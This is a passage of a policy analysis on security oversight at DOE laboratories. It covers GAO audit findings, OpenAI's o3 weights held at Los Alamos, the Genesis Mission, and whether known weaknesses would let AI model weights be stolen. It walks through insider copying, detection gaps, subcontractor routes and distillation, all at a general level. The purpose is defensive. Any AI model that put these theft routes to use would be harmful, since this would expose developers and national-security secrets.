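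The Office of Science gave laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approval authority over 20 projects at nine laboratories. These include two projects at Oak Ridge, one at Argonne and a $150 million supercomputing project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The office kept control of eight other projects for reasons that included staff shortages at a laboratory, poor performance and nuclear hazards. It can take back a director's authority if a project runs into trouble.

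NNSA did not delegate any approvals. Its lawyers advised that the role involves inherently governmental functions, which an agency cannot delegate outside the government. The Office of Science has been mostly exempt from DOE's project rules since 2011, but that does not obviously explain why a contractor could take on the same role there. However, NNSA obtained permission in September 2025 to combine some decisions and drop some independent reviews that the law does not require.

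#### DOE's reasons and GAO's objections

Officials expect the changes to save time and money. Science officials said the second approval was duplication because laboratory directors already reviewed the same documents as the federal officials. They also wanted to spend less effort on projects that were going well and more on those in difficulty. NNSA officials said a badly coordinated review can delay a project and reviewers' recommendations are not always clear.

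This reasoning works if DOE can tell early which projects are in trouble, and independent reviews are one way it finds out. On the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, the largest source of the agency's cost overruns, NNSA's own analysis attributed its late discovery of the problems partly to poor oversight and unreliable contractor data. The Office of Science has a better record, but GAO reported in 2008 that frequent peer reviews had contributed to it. DOE officials replied that a project's federal managers could still ask for a review if they were concerned.

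DOE may also have fewer people to conduct reviews. Its Office of Project Management lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, according to GAO, and had agreed to take on assessments for another DOE office.

GAO judged it too early to say whether the changes had saved money or caused harm, and neither DOE nor NNSA had set goals that would let them find out. GAO recommended that each set such goals. Both agreed, and both recommendations remain open. In February 2025, GAO had similarly criticized six NNSA reforms in high-risk areas, most of which lacked adequate goals and monitoring.

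The streamlining concerns buildings and equipment, so it does not directly weaken network security. In a related change, NNSA made construction a separate goal in its fiscal 2025 evaluations so that poor project management would affect a contractor's fee more directly. This could be a model for cybersecurity, which has no separate goal at Livermore.

### The shrinking federal workforce

With fewer inspectors, DOE depends more on what contractors report. Cleanup officials told GAO they expected to rely more on contractors' assurance systems because of staff shortages. Their office lost a third of its employees between fiscal 2023 and 2025. GAO reported that by the end of that period, 45 percent of the positions the office needed were vacant, and the vacancy rate at the Los Alamos cleanup field office was 62 percent.

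The losses included facility representatives, who monitor contractors' safety and compliance on site. Government Executive (2026) reported that 44 percent of these positions were vacant and that Los Alamos had one representative left. The office planned to hire 174 people in fiscal 2026. Even if nobody else left, it would then have about 1,030 employees, compared with the 1,515 it said it needed in 2023.

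NNSA has lost a smaller share of its federal staff, falling nearly 12 percent from 1,991 employees in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's account of an October 2026 GAO report. The number of employees in mission-critical jobs also continued to fall (Setty, 2026, *GAO Finds Workforce Slump In Nuclear Weapons Agency*). These totals don't show how many of the people who left worked in cybersecurity, physical security or the field offices, so the effect on security oversight is uncertain.

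The decline returned NNSA to roughly its fiscal 2022 level of about 1,800 employees, but the agency has more work now and was short of staff even before the decline. In 2020, NNSA's cost-estimating office concluded that the agency needed 684 more employees by fiscal 2026, a 41 percent increase, according to Government Executive (2024). Those figures imply a target of about 2,350, roughly 600 more than NNSA had in early 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same offices. In 2024, GAO found that NNSA's planned budget requests through fiscal 2026 were about 200 positions below the level in the 2020 study.

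GAO accepted that study and one other when it closed its 2015 recommendation that NNSA assess its staffing needs. NNSA still has to fill the positions before field offices can do the inspections needed to check whether a contractor's reports are accurate.

### Outside inspectors at the Defense Department

At the Defense Department, by contrast, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects contractors that hold classified information. In fiscal 2025 it conducted more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations, according to *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026), an account of an April 2026 GAO report. Nearly 60 percent of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information appeared on an unclassified system, and another 11.5 percent involved improper storage. In September 2025 the agency also had on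 record 1,032 open vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information.

These inspectors work for neither the company nor the office that needs its products, so they have less reason to overlook a problem. Their figures can also be compared directly from year to year, unlike a field office's verdict of "effective". But Collins does not say how many of the violations the inspectors found and how many the companies reported themselves. If companies reported most of them, the Defense Department's figures depend on self-assessment too.

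The figures can't show whether defense companies or the weapons laboratories protect secrets better. The Defense Department's inspectors cover thousands of facilities and may see many of them only occasionally, while NNSA has federal staff at each of its eight sites every day. DOE also has independent inspectors in its Office of Enterprise Assessments.

The Defense Department's agency has staffing problems as well. In 2019 it set up a central office to reduce its workload and manage risk. Participants in GAO's focus groups said this office was short of staff, did little to reduce risk and left companies dissatisfied. GAO found that the agency had never fully assessed the office's performance or the resources it needed. GAO recommended that the agency do so, plan how to address the workforce shortages, improve its tools for analyzing regional risks, and consult users more on a new data system.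 The Defense Department agreed to all four recommendations.

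## What is known about AI model weights at DOE laboratories

One DOE contractor already holds the weights of a private company's model, OpenAI's o3, which runs on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. Other AI projects at the laboratories raise different security questions because they give researchers remote access to companies' models or are meant to produce weights for publication. DOE's Genesis Mission, a national program to apply AI to science, could bring more weights to the laboratories. OpenAI, Los Alamos and DOE have said much more about what the models are for than about how they protect them.

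### Weights as files

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it answers a question. They are stored in files as arrays, according to *The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay. Anyone with the files, enough computing power and compatible software can run the model without its developer's help.

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To use the model, an operator copies the weights from storage and splits them across the memory of many processors, because one AI processor normally can't hold a terabyte. Security staff therefore have to protect the stored files, any backups, copies being sent to other machines, and the weights in memory, which the processors must decrypt before they can calculate with them.

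Ordinary users don't need a model's weight files to ask it questions, so a laboratory can let thousands of people use the model while letting only a few administrators handle the files. A laboratory can also use a model without holding its weights if the developer runs it on the developer's own servers. Companies and DOE use words such as "access" and "partnership" for both arrangements.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A thief gains nothing by stealing a laboratory's copy of such an "open-weight" model, but someone could still do harm by secretly altering the copy that researchers use.

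### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on January 30, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install one of its "o-series" models on Venado. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers at Livermore and Sandia.

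In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3 and had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, the type of processor that runs large AI models. The laboratory did not say how many chips o3 uses.

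Accounts differ on which network first held the weights. According to *The classified frontier*, the briefcases were needed because Venado was on a classified network with no outside connection. Vox reports that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and that the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August. If Vox is right, the weights spent up to three months on a less restricted system, though Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the internet. The laboratory's own wording is consistent with either account. Vox's account is probably the better one, because its reporter visited the site and interviewed the laboratory's head of high-performance computing.

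Triad National Security, the management and operating contractor that runs Los Alamos for NNSA, holds the copy. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in these announcements who owns the copy, whether OpenAI can inspect it or demand its return, or who would bear the loss if someone stole it.

| Publicly known measure | Who reported it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Hand delivery under armed guard | Vox | Theft on the way to the laboratory |
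| Classified network | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Access by people without clearance |
| No connection to the internet | Vox | Remote attack |
| Review of proposed uses, and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances | OpenAI | Harmful or unsafe use of the model |

Isolation is a strong defense against remote hackers but does much less against someone who already works on the system. To judge that insider risk, it would help to know how many administrators can read the files, whether the laboratory encrypts them in storage, and whether it would notice a large transfer to a removable drive. OpenAI and the laboratory did not include any of these details in their announcements, but they may have good security reasons for withholding them, so the omission is not evidence of weak protection.

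Users at the three weapons laboratories use the model on their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Vox also reported that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests now serves as training data for AI. A model can retain parts of what it was trained on, so anyone who stole weights that a laboratory had trained or adapted on classified data might obtain weapons secrets as well as a company's property. It is not clear from public accounts whether Los Alamos has adapted o3 in this way.

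According to Vox, the laboratory planned to open two more supercomputers in summer 2026, both designed for AI. One would be used for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

### Models used at other laboratories

Argonne, like Oak Ridge, is outside NNSA. It runs a service that gives researchers access to AI models on high-performance computers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). The models' weights are therefore on those machines, though the copies are not secret if the models are open-weight.

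Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer through an early-access program, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. AlphaEvolve writes variations of existing programs, which researchers test for speed and energy use. Google could run AlphaEvolve on its own servers, so the connection is not evidence that Oak Ridge holds Google's model weights.

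The laboratories also use commercial models more widely. Los Alamos said in January 2025 that the laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but most or all of these may need no copy of the weights at a laboratory.

| Arrangement | What researchers get | Weights at a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | OpenAI's o3 | Yes |
| Argonne's AI service | Models running on high-performance computers | Yes, but possibly open-weight models |
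| AlphaEvolve, Oak Ridge | Suggested improvements to scientific software | Not established |
| Genesis Mission gateway | A choice of companies' leading models | Not established |

### What the Genesis Mission requires

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI. The platform is to include computers that can train and run large models, and "domain-specific foundation models", which are large general models for particular fields of science. DOE would therefore build models as well as use those of companies.

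The order imposes several security duties on the Secretary:

- Run the platform according to the rules on classified information, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity.
- Set "uniform and stringent" data access and cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators who use its datasets, models or computers.
- Set procedures for vetting and authorizing users and collaborators.
- Arrange partnerships so that they preserve the security of federal research assets, with standard agreements for sharing models.

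The order does not mention model weights. Its rules on access to "models" would presumably cover them, but those rules do not distinguish between asking a model questions and copying its files, which need very different controls.

The order's deadlines also favor building the platform over securing it. The Secretary had 90 days to identify computing resources, 120 days to identify the first data and models, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one scientific problem. The order did require a plan within 120 days for bringing in outside datasets with suitable cybersecurity measures. But it set no date for the collaborators' security standards or the vetting procedures, and it does not require the Secretary to cover security in an annual report to the President.

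The order binds the Secretary, not the contractors, so any new standard for weights would probably have to be added to their contracts, as NNSA's cybersecurity directive was.

### Company partners and latest status

In February 2026, DOE launched a consortium for outside partners, and its members include Amazon Web Services, IBM and Databricks, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*. The consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 by the Genesis Mission's first anniversary in November.

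In July, DOE announced more than $800 million in promised contributions from the companies, according to the news list on its regularly updated web page *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025). By October the consortium's total had grown to $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, from companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Most of this probably involves no transfer of weights, because credits and "tokens", the units in which companies meter the use of a model, let researchers work on the companies' own systems.

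A July demonstration of the platform also supports this. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how users choose a model, generate a digital key and start work through a "Model Access Gateway". A single login is meant to serve people from the laboratories, universities and private companies. DOE showed a pre-recorded video, and the director of Savannah River's national laboratory spoke of using the platform "as it emerges", so it was probably not yet in general use.

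If the models stay on companies' servers, the gateway lets more people use them without distributing the weights. It also gives more people accounts. The 278 research teams that DOE chose in July came from 342 institutions, and all the teams were to get access to the platform. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

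Money is the main constraint that DOE acknowledges. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, said "we are limited by funding" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. By then, companies had committed a total of $2.5 billion, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 budget, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work. It is unclear how much of this money would pay for security.

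#### Models that DOE plans to publish

The first model in the program's open-weight initiative is Genesis-Science-1, which the company Arcee AI is developing with the laboratories. DOE hopes that open weights will give scientists shared tools for fields such as biology, fusion and materials research (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

Arcee AI (2026) announced that it would arrange the computing power and train the model, while laboratory scientists would supply data, design tests and judge the results. The company promised that the unfinished model would run approved tools in isolated environments, keep a record of its actions and not get "blanket access to DOE systems". It also promised that people would approve decisions about safety, security and publication.

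Arcee also said that laboratory material would enter the program only after DOE's release review. That review is the most important safeguard for an open model because, if the model retained sensitive data from its training material, DOE could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

### What auditors have said

In December 2025, the DOE Office of Inspector General named artificial intelligence among the department's main management challenges. It called for a "comprehensive governance framework," drawing on work the laboratories had already done, to guide how DOE develops and uses AI. It suggested that common standards could make the use of AI more consistent. A DOE official told the auditors that the department was writing an AI strategy and compliance plan to cover security, risk management and other concerns.

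The Inspector General's more detailed comments on AI were about data. DOE needed a catalog of its data, a shared vocabulary and common rules for describing datasets. The auditors didn't mention model weights. They published the report 23 days after the Genesis order, and the federal AI policies they cited were older.

The same report's findings on cybersecurity help explain why a framework from headquarters might not be enough. Some sites took cybersecurity direction from the federal offices that oversee them but not from DOE's chief information officer. Some resisted the chief information officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates" and preferred local solutions to problems that needed department-wide ones. Sites could raise the same objections to a rule on protecting model weights.

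The Inspector General listed intellectual property theft as a separate challenge and noted that contractors are responsible for research security. Model weights that a laboratory developed and kept private would fit that category, but the auditors' examples concerned research grants, foreign visitors and export controls. The office had also audited how DOE was bringing AI into its intelligence work and judged that the department needed to make progress.

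The main cybersecurity audits cannot show how well Los Alamos protects o3. GAO's network tests ended in 2009, and its 2022 audit came out before the laboratory had Venado. The Inspector General's evaluation of fiscal 2024 left out classified systems and finished in May 2025, the month the o3 weights arrived. Auditors may have examined Venado since then, but their findings would probably be classified.

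## Which weaknesses would carry over to guarding model weights

GAO appears to have published no audit of how a DOE laboratory guards model weights, so any judgment has to rest on audits of other things. Of six weaknesses that GAO found at DOE, the split insider threat program and the reliance on contractors' self-assessment carry over best. The slow procedure for excluding suppliers carries over worst, because Congress has since amended it and contractors have other ways to drop a firm. Even a strong inference shows only that weights would be easier to steal, not that anyone has stolen a model from a laboratory or is likely to.

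### The inference, premise by premise

Reasoning from a GAO finding to a conclusion about weights takes four premises:

1. GAO found a weakness at certain sites on a certain date.
2. The same rules, staff or systems would protect the weights.
3. Guarding weights depends on the control that GAO found to be weak.
4. The weakness still exists.

If all four premises are true, the weakness would make weights easier to steal or a theft harder to notice. GAO's audits usually establish the finding well, but the other three premises need separate evidence. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, for independent reasons, can be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true. The laboratory might still be vulnerable for some other reason, so doubt about this inference is not evidence of good security.

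The weights also have to be secret. In its study of weight theft, RAND (2024), a US research organization, left out models whose developers have published the weights.

### What guarding weights depends on

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if it found a real case, most experts who commented thought the method likely, or several vouched for non-public cases. It then set out what an organization would need to stop five increasingly capable kinds of attacker.

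| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Keep a log of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Track every copy of the weights; review suppliers' security |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Run an insider threat program; hire outside experts to attempt break-ins |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
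| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote its security levels for AI companies and did not intend them as a formal standard, so they don't bind the laboratories. But one of the five settings it considered was "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organization runs the model independently. The copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos fits that description.

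The experts largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2 and differed over details at level 3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The six weaknesses below all concern measures at levels 2 and 3, so the most disputed part of the study does not affect the claim that guarding weights depends on those measures.

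RAND also warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A well-isolated network gives little protection if an administrator takes a bribe or if a second copy of the weights is stored on a less secure machine.

### How well each weakness carries over

The table pairs each weakness with the closest measure in the study. The ratings in the last column are judgments, explained below.

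| Weakness GAO found | Closest measure from RAND | Level | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split insider threat program | Insider threat program | 3 | Fairly strong |
| Reliance on self-assessment | Outside reviews and attempted break-ins | 2 and 3 | Fairly strong |
| Incomplete continuous monitoring | Logs of all sensitive actions; tracking of copies | 2 | Moderate |
| Unclear duty to monitor subcontractors | Reviews of suppliers' security | 2 | Moderate |
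| Slow rule revision | Continuous adaptation to new security developments | 2 | Fairly weak |
| Supplier exclusion too slow to use | Security-minded choice of hardware suppliers | 3 | Weak |

#### Split responsibility for insider threats

On an isolated network, insiders are the most direct threat to the weights because somebody has to administer the machine. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail an administrator, or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else.

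DOE's old arrangement could have helped such a thief. Counterintelligence staff might have known that a foreign official had befriended an administrator, and site security staff might have known that the administrator had started working alone at night, without either group telling the other.

The revised order of December 2024 ended that split on paper. According to GAO, it also requires a steering committee to review the program's requirements every year and recommend where resources should go. It is still unclear whether funding will follow. In 2023, DOE's budget had no money dedicated to the part of the program that covers contractor-run weapons sites.

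The inference is fairly strong because the program covers the whole department and guarding weights clearly depends on it. The main doubt is whether the weakness persists, because GAO has not reported whether DOE now monitors user activity on every classified network. A supercomputer that three laboratories share is probably more likely to be monitored than a small stand-alone network.

#### Reliance on self-assessment

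When contractors assess their own security, gaps can stay open longer, which helps a thief. A contractor could honestly report that it logs every attempt to read the weights without having tested whether the log records a copy made by an administrator. At Los Alamos in 2009, GAO's testers found many vulnerabilities that the laboratory's own tests had missed, so this weakness has affected network security as well as construction and cleanup.

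To protect model weights, RAND recommends mandatory outside reviews at security level 2. At level 3, it adds testing by a well-funded outside team that can see the system's design and code, including tests of what an insider could do. At level 4, it recommends that the organization regularly try to steal its own weights. GAO's account of NNSA's current directive mentions federal approval of the contractors' programs for monitoring subcontractors, but no such tests.

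This weakness is the most likely of the six to persist, because NNSA relies on contractors by design and has fewer federal staff than in 2024. But the laboratories get outside scrutiny, some of it classified, from DOE's Inspector General and its Office of Enterprise Assessments. NNSA also intended to inspect high-risk security work directly. Public documents don't show whether NNSA would put a company's model weights in that category.

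#### Incomplete continuous monitoring

Thieves benefit if a security control fails and nobody checks it for months. The finding applies directly to the kind of machine that would hold model weights, because the ordinary computer systems GAO scored in 2022 included the supercomputers used for weapons design.

Los Alamos's strategy did not explain how staff would assess controls that software cannot check automatically. Several protections for weights need such assessment, including whether two people really approve each copy and whether staff destroy discarded drives. Livermore's strategy had no organization-wide monitoring requirements, so two teams that each held a copy of a model could have checked their controls at very different intervals.

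However, the finding was that monitoring strategies were incomplete, not that networks were unmonitored, and NNSA has since told contractors to complete the strategies. Progress has been slower across the department as a whole. In May 2025, DOE's chief information officer still had nine open recommendations from earlier GAO audits, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025). GAO had earlier recommended that DOE develop a cybersecurity risk management strategy. Department-wide progress matters for laboratories outside NNSA, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, because NNSA's new directive does not cover them.

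#### The duty to monitor subcontractors

A thief who cannot get into a laboratory's network may have more success targeting a firm that services the laboratory. The firm may hold system diagrams, passwords or failed drives. RAND's 38 attack methods include exploiting vendors that have access to information. RAND also describes an indirect attack on LastPass, a password management company, in which the attackers first exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

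Of the three contractors that denied having a duty to monitor subcontractors, only the one at Los Alamos runs a laboratory known to hold a company's secret weights. That contractor also said it gave priority to subcontracts involving classified networks or sensitive information, which would include work on the machine that runs o3. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about o3 than it first appears.

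NNSA's 2024 directive makes clear that the duty exists, but it does not provide the money and staff that Kansas City and Los Alamos said they lacked. How much this matters depends on whether subcontractors can reach the weights. A laboratory whose own employees handle all maintenance would face little risk from subcontractors, though it would still depend on the makers of its hardware and software.

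#### Slow rule revision

Outdated rules help a thief whose method the rule writers did not foresee. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain, and RAND expected recommendations on them to change rapidly. NNSA issued its current cybersecurity directive 45 months after the first target date. With the same delay, a rule on model weights planned for December 2027 would appear in September 2031.

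NNSA can act faster through program guidance, though. In December 2022, three months after GAO published its audit, it issued guidance telling contractors to check their subcontractors' compliance, and it could do the same for weights. A model's owner can also write security terms into its own agreement with the laboratory, and existing rules on passwords, access and logging already apply to weight files because they are files. The inference is therefore fairly weak. NNSA may well be slow to issue a directive again, but the delay would leave fewer gaps than its length suggests.

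#### Excluding a risky supplier

A slow exclusion procedure would give a supplier under a foreign government's influence more time to install equipment that copies weights. But the 2021 amendment dealt with the main causes of delay, and contractors can usually drop a firm without using the procedure.

The current text of the nuclear law, as PolicyRisk reproduces it, covers a classified supercomputer but probably not an unclassified machine that holds a company's model for biology research. For the unclassified machine, DOE would have to rely on its separate power over information technology suppliers. Excluding a firm under the nuclear law would not by itself remove it if it already had a maintenance contract.

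### Findings that do not carry over

Most of what GAO has reported about DOE, including the main areas of its July 2026 letter to the Secretary, has little to do with guarding model weights. The $4.8 billion in construction overruns shows that some contractors forecast badly, but a laboratory can overspend on a building and still protect its computers well.

The argument about self-assessment already covers how a contractor's poor reports hid the overruns for a time, so using that point again would count the same evidence twice.

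Some other findings carry over only in part:

- Guards who protect plutonium also keep intruders away from computers, but a thief with a password does not need to pass them.
- Building controls matter if they cool the machines that run a model. For level 3, RAND wants organizations to secure their whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.
- Lapses in screening foreign visitors matter mainly if the visitors get network accounts or can enter the rooms that hold the machines.

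### A worked example: who would notice a copy?

Suppose an AI vendor gives a weapons laboratory a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The model would take up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second could transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Slow disks would lengthen this, but the transfer would still take less than an hour.

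The example is hypothetical. It is not a description of how Los Alamos holds o3, and public accounts do not say who maintains that system. Custody might run as follows:

1. The vendor delivers an encrypted copy and hands over the key separately. It knows how many copies it delivered. Once the model is on an isolated network, it cannot see how many exist.
2. The M&O contractor decrypts the files, stores them, makes a backup and loads the model into the processors' memory. Its administrators can read the files, and its security staff keep the logs.
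3. A maintenance subcontractor replaces failed drives and updates the storage software. If the data on the drives is unencrypted, each discarded drive may contain part of the model. A technician with an administrator's password could copy all of it.
4. A federal official approves the system for use and also approves the contractor's program for monitoring subcontractors. The official mostly sees plans and reports, not live activity.

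Only the M&O contractor could notice someone copying the weights as it happened. The vendor has the most money to lose but can see the least. The subcontractor may see its technicians' work orders but not the files they open. The official would learn of the copy if the contractor reported it or an inspection found it, probably weeks or months later.

Even the contractor could easily miss an unauthorized copy. The machine's software reads the whole terabyte from storage every time it restarts, so one complete read is not suspicious. Security staff would have to compare each read with a schedule of restarts and backups, then check where the data went. They would also need an up-to-date list of authorized copies. In 2009 Los Alamos had no inventory of the classified files on its network, so an extra copy would not have stood out.

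The 13-minute transfer would only move the model to another machine on the same network, and somebody would still have to carry a drive out of the building. Searches at the door and a ban on personal devices near the machines are therefore useful even if the network monitoring fails.

The contractor would have to report any copy of the weights that its staff could not explain, but it might be reluctant to do so because the failure might reduce its fee. The penalty might be small, though, because NNSA's examples of a significant security issue concern Top Secret information, and a commercial model might not be classified at that level. The contractor might also be slow to tell the vendor, depending on what their agreement required.

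#### What a speed limit would do

For level 4, RAND recommends using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. An administrator could not raise this limit by changing a software setting. At one million bytes a second, copying the terabyte would take more than 11 days, so a guard who checked weekly would find the copy at most about 60 percent complete.

The same limit would hardly affect people who asked the model questions. A 1,000-word answer is about 6,000 bytes, so the link could carry more than 160 such answers every second. But the limit would seriously hinder researchers who wanted to adapt the model or move it to another machine. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. The arithmetic supports the first group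 when people mostly use the model to get written answers, provided the limit covers every way out of the system, including the maintenance ports.

### "Classified networks are better guarded"

Much of the recent evidence of weak security comes from unclassified systems, but the most valuable weights may sit on classified ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the weaknesses would carry over. Isolation blocks most remote attacks, and RAND requires a completely isolated network at level 5, with protection equivalent to the government's rules for Top Secret intelligence.

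But a classified network does not necessarily meet that standard. On the classified network that GAO tested at Los Alamos in 2009, users had more access than their jobs required. GAO later found incomplete monitoring of user activity on classified networks. RAND includes digital access to isolated networks among its 38 methods of attack. It cites breaches of US intelligence agencies and of Iran's nuclear program as proof that security can fail despite heavy investment.

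According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the protected areas built into today's processors may not be enough for highly sensitive national security work. It proposes special hardware that would guard a model's weights even while the model is running.

The objection does not apply to secret weights on unclassified machines. Laboratories outside NNSA mainly do open science, and DOE's Genesis Mission could bring them more models from companies. For weights on these laboratories' unclassified machines, the Inspector General's findings on missing patches and poorly controlled administrator accounts are more direct evidence than anything GAO found at the weapons sites.

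### "Laboratories know how to resist foreign spies"

AI companies may be worse than the laboratories at stopping a foreign state. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protect their weights from cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. RAND's requirements for level 4 include staff with experience dealing with intelligence agencies, which a weapons laboratory is more likely to have than a young company.

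AI companies may be stronger in the basics. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect AI companies' technical know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) thought most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower security levels, which match good industry practice, and that the highest levels might require government help. The companies are seeking some of that help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and national security leaders, who are working on a technical plan for level 5. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In 2024, RAND had judged that level 5 was not yet achievable.

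The public record does not show whether DOE or the AI companies have better security. GAO and the Inspector General have published faults at DOE for decades, while much of the public evidence on the companies consists of their own commitments. DOE's longer list of known faults may just reflect more auditing. The lack of known thefts is also hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A leak need not be a theft, so the two accounts are compatible. RAND also notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

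For a vendor's model, though, the comparison matters less than it seems, because the laboratory's copy is in addition to the company's. If a thief had a 10 percent chance of stealing the model from the company and, independently, a 2 percent chance of stealing it from the laboratory, the chance of it being stolen from at least one of them would be 11.8 percent. The laboratory would therefore raise the total risk despite being five times safer than the company.

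The comparison matters more when DOE has to choose where to keep a single copy of a model, such as one that a laboratory trained on its own data. If the data is classified, the laboratory's experience with foreign spies is a strong reason to keep the weights at the laboratory, and keeping them at a company's office may not be legal.

### "Weights can be copied with nothing missing"

Nuclear sites can detect missing plutonium by weighing what they have, but an inventory would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The laboratories' experience guarding nuclear material is therefore weak evidence about how they would guard weights. Their experience with classified documents is a closer comparison, and it includes the 1999 espionage scandal.

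Weights are in one respect easier to monitor than most secrets, because they are so large. A weapon drawing may be a few million bytes, and a person can carry an important idea out in memory, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. RAND expected the size of leading models to make unauthorized copying easier to detect or prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly contrast weights, which an organization can keep on a few secured servers, with know-how, which is spread across code, conversations and people's minds.

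A theft of weights is also harder to undo, because police can recover stolen plutonium but a thief who has copied a model can copy it again. Many of a model's safeguards are built into the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities*, a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. Discovering the theft a year later would still let the government and the vendor prepare for misuse, but not recover the model. For weights, a control that stops a copy in progress is therefore more useful than one that finds it at the next review, and most of the controls GAO has checked at DOE are of the second type.

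A thief might not need the weight files, because someone with an ordinary account can ask a model a very large number of questions and train another model to imitate the answers. RAND includes this method, called distillation, among its 38 attack vectors and recommends limiting how many questions one account can ask. On an isolated network, the thief would still have to take the answers out, but the answers would be far smaller than the model, so a limit on transfer speed designed for a terabyte of weights might not stop the theft.
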